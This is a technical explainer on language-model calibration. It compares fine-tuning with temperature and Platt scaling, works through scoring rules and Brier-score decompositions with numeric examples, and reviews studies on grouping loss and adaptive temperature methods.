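# Fine-tuning versus temperature scaling for language-model calibration, and how to test the difference

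## Calibration, confidence and temperature scaling

A language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. It computes a probability for each possible next piece, and a user can read its confidence from these probabilities or from a number the model writes in its answer. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer or check it first.

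Developers can improve calibration by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further, or by leaving the model unchanged and correcting its probabilities afterwards. The simplest such correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number. If a fine-tuned model has a lower calibration error than the original, it may have learned when it is likely to be wrong, or it may only have become less confident overall. Calibration error alone cannot distinguish these cases, and temperature scaling could have lowered the model's confidence with almost no computation.

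### What calibration means

For a model that gives an answer $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$, when the correct answer is $Y$, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this exactly with finite data, so evaluators group answers of similar confidence and count how many in each group are right. The table below does this for an invented model that answers 1,000 two-option questions, gets 650 right, and shows only three levels of confidence.

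| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of answers that are right against the model's confidence, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model is overconfident at 0.90 and at 0.80, but its ordering is sound because answers with higher confidence are right more often. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence values are.

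Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all between right and wrong answers. Someone who assigned 0.65 to all 1,000 answers would be perfectly calibrated but would give no help in choosing which answers to check. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of correction methods, describes using a constant like this as the easiest way to calibrate any classifier, but one that removes all its power to discriminate.

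Calibration also depends on the questions a model is asked. A model may be calibrated on trivia but overconfident on law, so it matters whether a test is in-domain (on the kind of data used for training or fitting) or out-of-domain (on another kind).

### Four ways to read a confidence

For a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can list the options with letters in the prompt and read the probability that the model gives each letter as its next token (a word or part of a word). The highest of these probabilities is the confidence. Listing the options first helps because, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, there is otherwise ambiguity among paraphrases of a single answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". An evaluator can still combine the token probabilities of a free-form answer, for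 instance by taking their geometric mean so that longer answers are not penalized, but the result scores one particular wording and need not behave like a probability of being right.

A second way to measure the model's confidence is what Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). The evaluator shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "True". This works for any claim that one can state in a sentence, including claims the model did not produce.

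Verbalized confidence is simpler still. The user prompts the model to write an answer and a numerical probability that the answer is correct. This needs no access to the model's internals, so it is the natural choice for a commercial model that returns only text.

The last method is to ask the same question many times and measure agreement. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample a set of answers, use a second language model to group those that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. If seven of ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" are Paris, two are Rome and one is Berlin, the confidence is 0.7. "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer here, whereas token probabilities alone don't group answers by meaning.

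The same model may look well calibrated on one of these readings and poorly calibrated on another. For example, a model could write "90%" after every answer while its sampled answers differ from run to run. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) also shows that the text placed before an answer when reading its token probabilities can determine whether those probabilities or the written numbers look better calibrated. A comparison of a model before and after training therefore has to use the same reading and the same prompt, and a correction fitted to one reading should not be expected to suit another.

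### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a large text collection, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the prediction error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Nakkiran and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some calibration from this stage alone. Suppose a pretrained model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Moving some probability away from its most likely answer in just those cases would lower its training loss, and they argue that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument holds only where the model can in effect work out its own confidence before it starts to write.

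*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training, the stage after pretraining, into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on selected examples of requests with good responses. Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Another form, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The third and newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a rule that checks the answer, for example whether the final number in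 a math problem is correct. Some recipes apply the three methods in this order, and others rearrange or repeat them.

Pretraining and SFT penalise the model for giving low probability to the actual next token, so their objective depends directly on the model's probabilities. RLHF and ordinary RLVR reward whole responses, and the reward does not depend on whether the model's confidence in a response was accurate unless the designer adds a term for it.

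Many experiments on calibration do not retrain all of a model's weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, a cheaper way to fine-tune. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition to it, so that the layer uses

$$W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, that leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. Even so, a LoRA adapter is a far more flexible instrument than a temperature. It acts inside the network, where it can raise confidence on one question and lower it on another that started at the same level.

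### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

For each option $k$ the model computes a raw score, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before that step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. A larger $T$ brings them closer together, until they are nearly equal at very high values, and a $T$ below 1 moves the leading option's probability towards 1. For example, if a four-option question has logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the leading option has a probability of 0.81 at $T = 1$ and 0.55 at $T = 2$. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps the options in the same order, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

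With two options, the formula reduces to dividing the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, by $T$. At $T = 2$, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 0.90 becomes 0.75. Similarly, 0.80 becomes 0.67, and 0.50 stays at 0.50. These are the shares of right answers in the table above, so dividing the log-odds by 2 removes all of the invented model's calibration error.

To find $T$, one needs a calibration set: labelled examples, kept apart from the training and test data, that serve only to fit the correction. The usual choice is the $T$ with the lowest log loss on these $n$ examples,

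$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_T(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the rescaled model gives to the correct option $y_i$ for question $x_i$. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this loss is convex as a function of $1/T$, so that any ordinary optimiser will find the minimum. They also identify a trap. If the model happens to answer every calibration example correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the "correction" drives all confidence to 100%. With a small calibration set that can happen by luck. One remedy is to forbid values of $T$ below 1.

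Temperature scaling can be applied to probabilities when a company's interface does not return logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same answer as scaling the logits. They also distinguish the calibration temperature from the setting that users adjust to make generated text more or less varied. Both enter the same formula, but users choose the text-generation setting by taste, while the calibration temperature comes from labelled data.

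Platt scaling has two parameters. It takes the logit $z$ of a single confidence, multiplies it by $a$, adds $b$, and converts the result back to a probability $q$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

With $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling for two options. A nonzero $b$ shifts every logit up or down by the same amount. If claims to which a model gives 0.50 are true only 30% of the time, temperature scaling can't correct the error because it leaves 0.50 unchanged at every temperature, while Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.85$ moves it to 0.30. Platt scaling also suits verbalized confidence, which is a single number without option logits. However, a written "100%" has an infinite logit, so one has to cap it first. Both methods are forms of post-hoc recalibration, which is any correction fitted to the confidence of a finished model.

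### Where the methods came from

Temperature scaling is older than neural language models. According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox used the one-parameter form in 1958 to test whether forecasts of two-outcome events were calibrated. A fitted $T$ other than 1 is evidence that the forecasts vary too much or too little. John Platt published the two-parameter version in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities.

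Guo and colleagues applied the one-parameter form to modern neural networks in 2017 and called it temperature scaling. They had found that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. They attributed this to training: once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence, and it eventually becomes more confident than its accuracy on new data warrants. They then compared six corrections on image and document classifiers. For a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a generalisation with 10,100 parameters in this case, overfitted the calibration set and raised the error to 25.5%. When they allowed each class its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers came out nearly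 equal, so the more flexible method was in effect using a single temperature.

This result makes temperature scaling the natural baseline for any claim about calibration training. It is limited, though, because the classifiers chose from fixed lists of classes, and Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration and test data came from the same distribution. Some post-hoc methods also now recalibrate better than a single temperature. In nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, but none on language models, Berta and colleagues found that a carefully regularised form of matrix scaling ranked first on average among multiclass methods.

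### Scores for confidence

Write $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $n$ answers into bins $S_b$ by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|S_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\bigr|.$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf is the mean confidence. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the invented model it is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.13 + 0, or about 0.10. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Estimates from small samples are also biased.

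The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that always assigns 0.50 scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has a true probability $p$ of being right and the model assigns it $q$, the expected score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest at $q = p$. The score reflects both miscalibration (its reliability part) and how well the model separates likely from unlikely cases (its resolution part).

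Log loss, the quantity that fits $T$, is another proper scoring rule. For a single confidence per answer it is

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[\,o_i \log c_i + (1-o_i)\log(1-c_i)\,\bigr].$$

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, and a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes it infinite. Berta and colleagues therefore prefer the Brier score for comparisons.

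The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination alone:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged. For much the same reason, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) recommend looking at calibration, discrimination and overall performance side by side in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*.

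To show how the scores behave together, the table below compares the invented model with three alternatives that give the same 1,000 answers, 650 of them right. The last is a fine-tuned version that is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It gives a confidence of 0.80 to 500 answers, of which 400 are right, and 0.50 to the other 500, of which 250 are right.

| Version | ECE | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
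|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.231 | 0.675 | 0.62 |
| Original with $T = 2$ | 0 | 0.217 | 0.624 | 0.62 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.647 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 0.205 | 0.597 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning and temperature scaling both reduce ECE from 0.10 to zero. So does the useless constant, which even beats the original model on the Brier score. Reporting only the ECE of the original and fine-tuned models would therefore make the whole fall look like a gain from training. The gain attributable to training is the difference between the fine-tuned model and the rescaled original, which is about 0.012 on the Brier score and 0.04 on AUROC.

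The example holds accuracy fixed, but real training usually changes it. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. Its ECE is $|a - q|$, where $a$ is its accuracy. With $q$ at 0.90, a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75% lowers the ECE from 0.25 to 0.15 and the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.21, although the model's confidence is unchanged. A fine-tuned model can therefore look better calibrated simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Among other checks, Yang and colleagues propose scoring two models only on the questions that both get right or both get wrong.

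## What rescaling can and cannot change

Temperature and Platt scaling use only the model's confidence. If a model gives two answers the same confidence, Platt scaling moves both to the same new value, even when one answer is far more likely to be right. Splitting the Brier score into parts shows how much of the error such a correction can remove.

### Splitting the Brier score

Sort the $n$ answers into groups, so that all $n_k$ answers in group $k$ have the same confidence $c_k$. Let $a_k$ be the share of right answers in the group and $a$ the share over all groups. For an answer with outcome $o_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong),

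$$(c_k - o_i)^2 = (c_k - a_k)^2 + (a_k - o_i)^2 + 2(c_k - a_k)(a_k - o_i).$$

Averaging over the group removes the last term, because $a_k$ is the average of the outcomes. The middle term becomes $a_k(1-a_k)$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The average of $a_k(1-a_k)$ over all answers equals $a(1-a)$ minus the spread of the $a_k$ around $a$, which gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

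Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is zero for a calibrated model. Resolution is large when some groups of predictions are nearly always right and others are often wrong. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. It is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%.

A correction replaces each confidence $c$ with some $g(c)$. A strictly increasing $g$ keeps the confidences in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. The groups also contain the same answers, so only reliability can change, not resolution or uncertainty. The best such correction sets $g(c_k) = a_k$, which reduces the Brier score to uncertainty minus resolution.

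A correction that gives two groups the same new confidence merges them and usually loses resolution. A correction that uses only the confidence cannot split a group, so it cannot increase resolution. Berta and colleagues state the same result for proper scoring rules in general, and they rank correction methods by how much they reduce the Brier score. Any reduction must come from better calibration, because the underlying model is the same. This inference fails when fine-tuning changes the weights, because the fine-tuned model can have a lower Brier score through better reliability, better resolution or higher accuracy.

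Rescaling can change AUROC without changing resolution. Suppose a model is right more often when its confidence is lower, with an AUROC of 0.35. Platt scaling would fit a negative $a$, which reverses the order of the confidence scores and raises the AUROC to 0.65. Resolution stays the same because the same answers are still grouped together.

The most extreme correction gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy $a$. This constant base-rate forecast has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score is exactly $a(1-a)$. If a model's own confidence scores give a Brier score above $a(1-a)$, its user would get a better Brier score by ignoring them and using $a$ for every answer.

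### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 630 right. Before calibration training, it gives 600 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 75% of them are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.80, and 45% of them are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.26. Its Brier score is 0.0730 (reliability) − 0.0216 (resolution) + 0.2331 (uncertainty, 0.63 × 0.37) = 0.2845. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.63 would produce a better Brier score, 0.2331.

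After fine-tuning, the model gives the same answers with different confidence. It assigns a confidence of 0.90 to 400 answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.45 to the other 600, of which 45% are right.

| Version | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.26 | 0.0730 | 0.0216 | 0.2845 | 0.65 |
| Untrained, best temperature | 0.09 | 0.0103 | 0.0216 | 0.2218 | 0.65 |
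| Untrained, Platt scaling | 0 | 0 | 0.0216 | 0.2115 | 0.65 |
| Constant 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2331 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 0.0486 | 0.1845 | 0.73 |

The temperature with the lowest log loss is about 3.4. It lowers the confidence of 0.95 to 0.70 and the confidence of 0.80 to 0.60, which nearly corrects the larger group but leaves the smaller one 15 points too high. No temperature can fully correct the smaller group, because its answers are right only 45% of the time and temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 0.50 to below it. Platt scaling with $a = 0.83$ and $b = -1.36$ moves the two confidences to 0.75 and 0.45, which removes all the reliability error.

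No correction of the untrained scores, however flexible, can bring the Brier score below 0.2115, because it must give all answers that share a confidence the same new value. The fine-tuned model reaches 0.1845 because it separates such answers. For example, the 600 answers at 0.95 might have included 400 that were right 90% of the time and 200 that were right 45% of the time. Fine-tuning would then have kept the 400 near the top and moved the 200 down to join the weaker group.

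### What part of a gain belongs to training

Let $B_0$ be the Brier score of the untrained model and $B_1$ that of the fine-tuned one. Fit the same kind of correction to each and call the resulting scores $B_0^*$ and $B_1^*$. Then

$$\underbrace{B_0 - B_1}_{\text{raw gain}} = \underbrace{(B_0 - B_0^*)}_{\substack{\text{gain from recalibrating}\\ \text{the untrained model}}} + \underbrace{(B_0^* - B_1^*)}_{\substack{\text{gap once both}\\ \text{are recalibrated}}} - \underbrace{(B_1 - B_1^*)}_{\substack{\text{tuned model's leftover}\\ \text{scale error}}}.$$

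The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any score and any correction. Most papers on calibration training report the raw gain, but the difference in score between the two recalibrated models shows what training added beyond rescaling. The table below applies the identity to three possible results of training the example model, with Platt scaling as the correction.

| Result of training | Raw gain | Recalibrating the untrained model | Gap once both are recalibrated | Leftover scale error |
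|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.45, as above | 0.1000 | 0.0730 | 0.0270 | 0 |
| Same groups, but with confidences of 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.0855 | 0.0730 | 0.0270 | 0.0145 |
| 0.63 for every answer | 0.0514 | 0.0730 | −0.0216 | 0 |

In the top row, rescaling with two fitted numbers would have produced nearly three quarters of the raw gain. In the middle row, training separates right answers from wrong ones just as well but leaves the model overconfident, so the raw gain understates what training achieved. In the bottom row, training eliminates all discrimination but still cuts the ECE from 0.26 to zero and improves the Brier score by 0.05. Only the negative gap shows the lost discrimination.

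The size of the gap depends on the correction, and a weaker correction makes fine-tuning look more beneficial than it is. With temperature scaling instead of Platt scaling, the raw gain of 0.1000 in the top row splits into 0.0627 from recalibration and a gap of 0.0373. The gap is 0.0103 larger than with Platt scaling because a temperature can't remove that much of the untrained model's scale error, which then counts as a benefit of training.

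A rise in accuracy can by itself lower the Brier score through the uncertainty term, so the gap between the two models' scores includes that effect. This problem doesn't arise when both models assess the same fixed list of true and false claims, because the share of true claims is then the same for both.

### Grouping loss

In the example, the answers at 0.95 concealed two kinds of question. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to measure this in real networks. Let $S$ be the confidence, $C$ the accuracy among all cases with that confidence, and $Q$ the true probability of being right on the particular case. The expected Brier score is then

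$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

Calibration loss is another name for the reliability term, and the other two terms add up to uncertainty minus resolution. Grouping loss is the part that a better-informed model could remove. In an example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a classifier with a confidence of 0.7 is right 70% of the time overall, but 60% of the time in one region of its input and 80% in another. If the regions are of equal size, the grouping loss is 0.01. They also prove that any invertible recalibration map, including every strictly increasing one, leaves grouping loss unchanged.

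For a factual question with a fixed answer, $Q$ is either 0 or 1, so in principle all the remaining loss is grouping loss. The amount that training can remove in practice depends on the information the model has learned.

Nobody observes $Q$, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sort cases into bins by confidence and use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions according to the network's internal representation of the input. They build the tree on half of the data and compare the regions' accuracies on the other half. A bin has grouping loss if accuracy differs between its regions by more than chance would produce. They also correct for binning, which pools cases with slightly different confidences and so hides some calibration loss and creates artificial grouping loss.

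One experiment used BART, a 2019 language model, to judge whether a question belonged to a stated topic. The model had trained on five of the ten topics. Its confidence was corrected with isotonic regression, a flexible method that fits a nondecreasing step function to the calibration set.

| Test topics | Accuracy | Calibration loss, before and after | Grouping loss (lower bound), before and after |
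|---|---|---|---|
| Five seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Five unseen | 71.1% | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.015 → 0.015 |

Recalibration removed the calibration loss in both settings but didn't affect the grouping loss. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern, with substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys and tattoos of familiar objects but little or none on ordinary photographs. These results suggest that training can add more to rescaling when the questions differ from those the model trained on. However, a lower bound of zero doesn't prove that there was no grouping loss, since dividing the cases more finely might have revealed some.

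### Questions with several options

Applying a strictly increasing function to each answer's confidence can't change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Temperature scaling can change that ranking when there are more than two options, because the confidence in the leading option depends on all the logits, and the same temperature can affect two questions differently.

| Logits of the four options | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.5$ |
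|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 1.2, 0, −8, −8 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The question with logits (2, 0, 0, 0) has three options moderately far below the leading one. Halving the temperature shrinks the probabilities of all three, which moves a lot of probability to the leading option. The other question has only one strong alternative, and its logit is closer to the leading option's. So the question with lower confidence at $T = 1$ has higher confidence at $T = 0.5$, and the AUROC across questions can change slightly in either direction. To prevent this, an evaluator can apply Platt scaling with a positive $a$ to the leading option's probability alone.

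Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options within a single question. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear correction with this guarantee. Any other method that multiplies the vector of logits by a matrix and adds constants will change the top-ranked option for some questions, so a more flexible correction that always preserves the answers has to be nonlinear.

Temperature scaling has another weakness when there are many options, because it offers no control over where the probability taken from the leading option goes. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) analyse classifiers whose classes overlap, so that some inputs could belong to either of two classes. They assume that the network has high confidence in every training label and that its scores change little very close to a training example.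 The network then gives a new input in the overlap high confidence in whichever class its nearest training example happened to have.

Suppose there are 100 classes and the truth for such an input is an even chance between two of them. A temperature can bring the leading class down from near certainty to 0.50, but it spreads the other 0.50 over all 99 remaining classes, and the real rival gets about 0.005. Chidambaram and Ge measure the error by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. For $k$ classes it is at least of order

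$$(1 - \alpha - 1/k)\,\log k,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the amount of overlap. Guessing uniformly at random also has an error that grows like $\log k$, so with many overlapping classes the rescaled model is asymptotically no better than random. This is true even if the person choosing the temperature knows the true probabilities. They contrast it with a version of Mixup, a training method that blends examples and their labels, so that the network learns intermediate probabilities for inputs that lie between examples. Under some further conditions on the data, the error of the Mixup-trained network stays below a constant however many classes there are.

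The theorem is stronger evidence than the experiments that accompany it. On two heavily overlapping classes, Chidambaram and Ge report a log loss of 4.30 after temperature scaling and 0.82 for Mixup. But a very high temperature makes both classes equally likely, which gives a log loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, on any two-class test. The temperature they fitted was therefore far from the best one for the test data, and Mixup also did worse than a uniform guess. Their image results have the same problem. With half the labels of one ten-class dataset altered, temperature scaling gives 4.18 and Mixup 1.50, while a uniform guess would give 2.30. These figures can't show how well the best temperature would have done.

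The theorem also concerns the probabilities of all the classes, while most tests of language models measure only whether confidence in the chosen answer is right on average. A temperature might still achieve that. The theorem also assumes that the network has fitted every training label. A language model fine-tuned for many passes over a small dataset may come close to this, but one fresh from pretraining is less likely to.

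### Why temperature works differently in free text

When a model writes free text, temperature acts on each token in turn. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) shows that this does not rescale the probabilities of whole answers. In the paper's example, a language model chooses an action for a robot. "Tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" each have a probability of 0.3, and irrelevant answers share the remaining 0.1. Two of the answers begin with "tap", so the first token is "tap" with probability 0.6 and "close" with probability 0.3.

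Someone might set $T = 2$ to make this model less confident. The table compares applying that temperature to each token with applying it to whole answers, treating the irrelevant answers as a single answer.

| Answer | Original | $T = 2$ on each token | $T = 2$ on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap cabinet | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Tap door | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Close door | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
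| Irrelevant | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

When three answers are equally likely and two of them share a first word, raising the temperature makes the third, "close door", more likely than the other two. Lowering the temperature makes it less likely, and its probability approaches zero as $T$ does. An answer's new probability therefore depends on more than its old probability, so the guarantees about AUROC and accuracy no longer apply.

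Lowering the token temperature can make a model's output more random, the opposite of the intended effect. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that writes two tokens. The first is nearly a coin flip, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. If the model writes the likelier token, the second is nearly a coin flip too, but if it writes the other, the second is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the likelier first token more often, which leads to the more uncertain continuation. Over part of the temperature range, this makes the output as a whole more random.

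Rescaling the probabilities of whole answers exactly would require summing over every possible text. Shih and colleagues approximate it by fine-tuning. They weight each training text by its probability under the original model, raised to the power $(1-T)/T$, so that at a temperature below 1 the model trains mostly on texts that were already likely under the original model. On a multiple-choice analogy task, this improved the accuracy of GPT-2, an early language model, by 10% over token-by-token scaling. Although a single number, the temperature, specifies this rescaling, applying it took a training run and changed the model's answers.

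A simpler solution is to reduce the confidence in a free-text answer to one number before rescaling it. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) use a form of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the options, and apply a temperature to those two probabilities. On six question-answering datasets, fitting a temperature to each dataset's own labels reduced the average ECE of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat 7B from 0.127 to 0.029. The share of sampled answers that agree can also serve as the single number, as long as all the samples are drawn at the same temperature.

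### Corrections in order of flexibility

Whether training adds anything beyond a correction depends on the type of correction. The table lists the main types from least to most flexible.

| Correction | Information it uses | What one has to fit | Can it add resolution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Confidence | One number | No, apart from the multi-option exception |
| Platt scaling | Confidence | Two numbers | No |
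| Isotonic regression | Confidence | A nondecreasing step function | No, and it may lose some |
| One temperature per domain | Confidence and subject | One number per domain | Yes, across domains |
| Input-dependent temperature | Confidence and the model's internal representation | A small network | Yes |
| Probe on hidden states | The model's internal representation | A classifier | Yes |

Isotonic regression can follow a calibration curve of any rising shape, but it gives the same value to all confidences on a flat step, and these ties can reduce the AUROC. In the tabular and image benchmarks of Berta and colleagues, smooth corrections generally beat stepwise ones. Platt scaling was among the three best methods for two-class problems, so the extra flexibility of isotonic regression does not guarantee a better result.

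A correction that uses the subject as well as the confidence can assign different values to answers with the same original confidence, which no map of confidence alone can do. Suppose the 200 weak answers at 0.95 in the worked example were all about law, and no others were. Platt scaling fitted to the law answers would move them to 0.45, and a separate fit to the rest would move the other confidences to 0.90 and 0.45. The Brier score would be 0.1845, the same as the fine-tuned model's, with no change to the model's weights.

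Shen and colleagues tested how much it helps to use a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Their own method, Thermometer, predicts a temperature for a new subject without labels from that subject. A small network predicts a temperature from the model's internal representation of each question, and the subject's temperature is the average of these predictions. They train the network on labelled questions from other subjects. The figures below are averages over subjects for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B.

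| Correction | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.191 |
| One temperature, fitted on the other 56 subjects | 0.119 | 0.166 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.162 |
| A temperature per subject, fitted on its own test labels | 0.062 | 0.161 |

One shared temperature improved the Brier score by 0.025, compared with 0.030 for a separate temperature for each subject, though the separate temperatures had the advantage of being chosen using the test labels. The shared temperature looks further behind on ECE. When Shen and colleagues used Thermometer to set a temperature for each question, calibration was slightly worse than with the subject average. On a more varied set of tasks, Thermometer did about as well as a shared temperature for the same model.

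In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for every token. They add one transformer layer, like those in the model itself, which takes the model's last hidden state and outputs a temperature. All the logits for the next token are divided by this temperature, so the most likely token never changes. They train the layer on general instructions and responses, with a loss that pushes up the probability of the model's most likely token when it is correct and pulls all the probabilities towards equality when it is wrong.

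On MMLU this method, Adaptive Temperature Scaling, cut the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature reached only 0.270. The comparison is unfair because Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature on instruction data rather than exam questions, and with ordinary log loss. When they trained the adaptive version with ordinary log loss instead of their new loss function, its ECE was 0.226, which removed about 70% of its advantage over the single temperature. They do not report results for a single temperature fitted with the new loss.

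The model answered 47.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a constant forecast at that base rate would have a Brier score of 0.249. The uncorrected model (0.313) and the single temperature (0.295) both scored worse than this, while the adaptive method scored better (0.227). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the adaptive method had by far the lowest ECE for all three models that Xie and colleagues tested. Yet its Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's for each model, for example 0.264 against 0.218 for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

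There is better evidence that a model can give the same confidence to kinds of question that it answers with different accuracy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied 12 pretrained language models on four benchmarks in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026). They learned a representation in which questions with similar calibration errors are close together, then averaged the errors of neighbouring questions to find regions where a model was overconfident or underconfident. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse of these regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region held 41% of the test questions on average.

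Temperature scaling and isotonic regression reduced the overall error in this study but were less reliable within the regions, often making well-calibrated ones worse. A local correction based on the learned representation reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions. Its advantage over isotonic regression was greatest where calibration varied most between questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also found that this variation grew with model size in several model families, which would make a single temperature less adequate for larger models.

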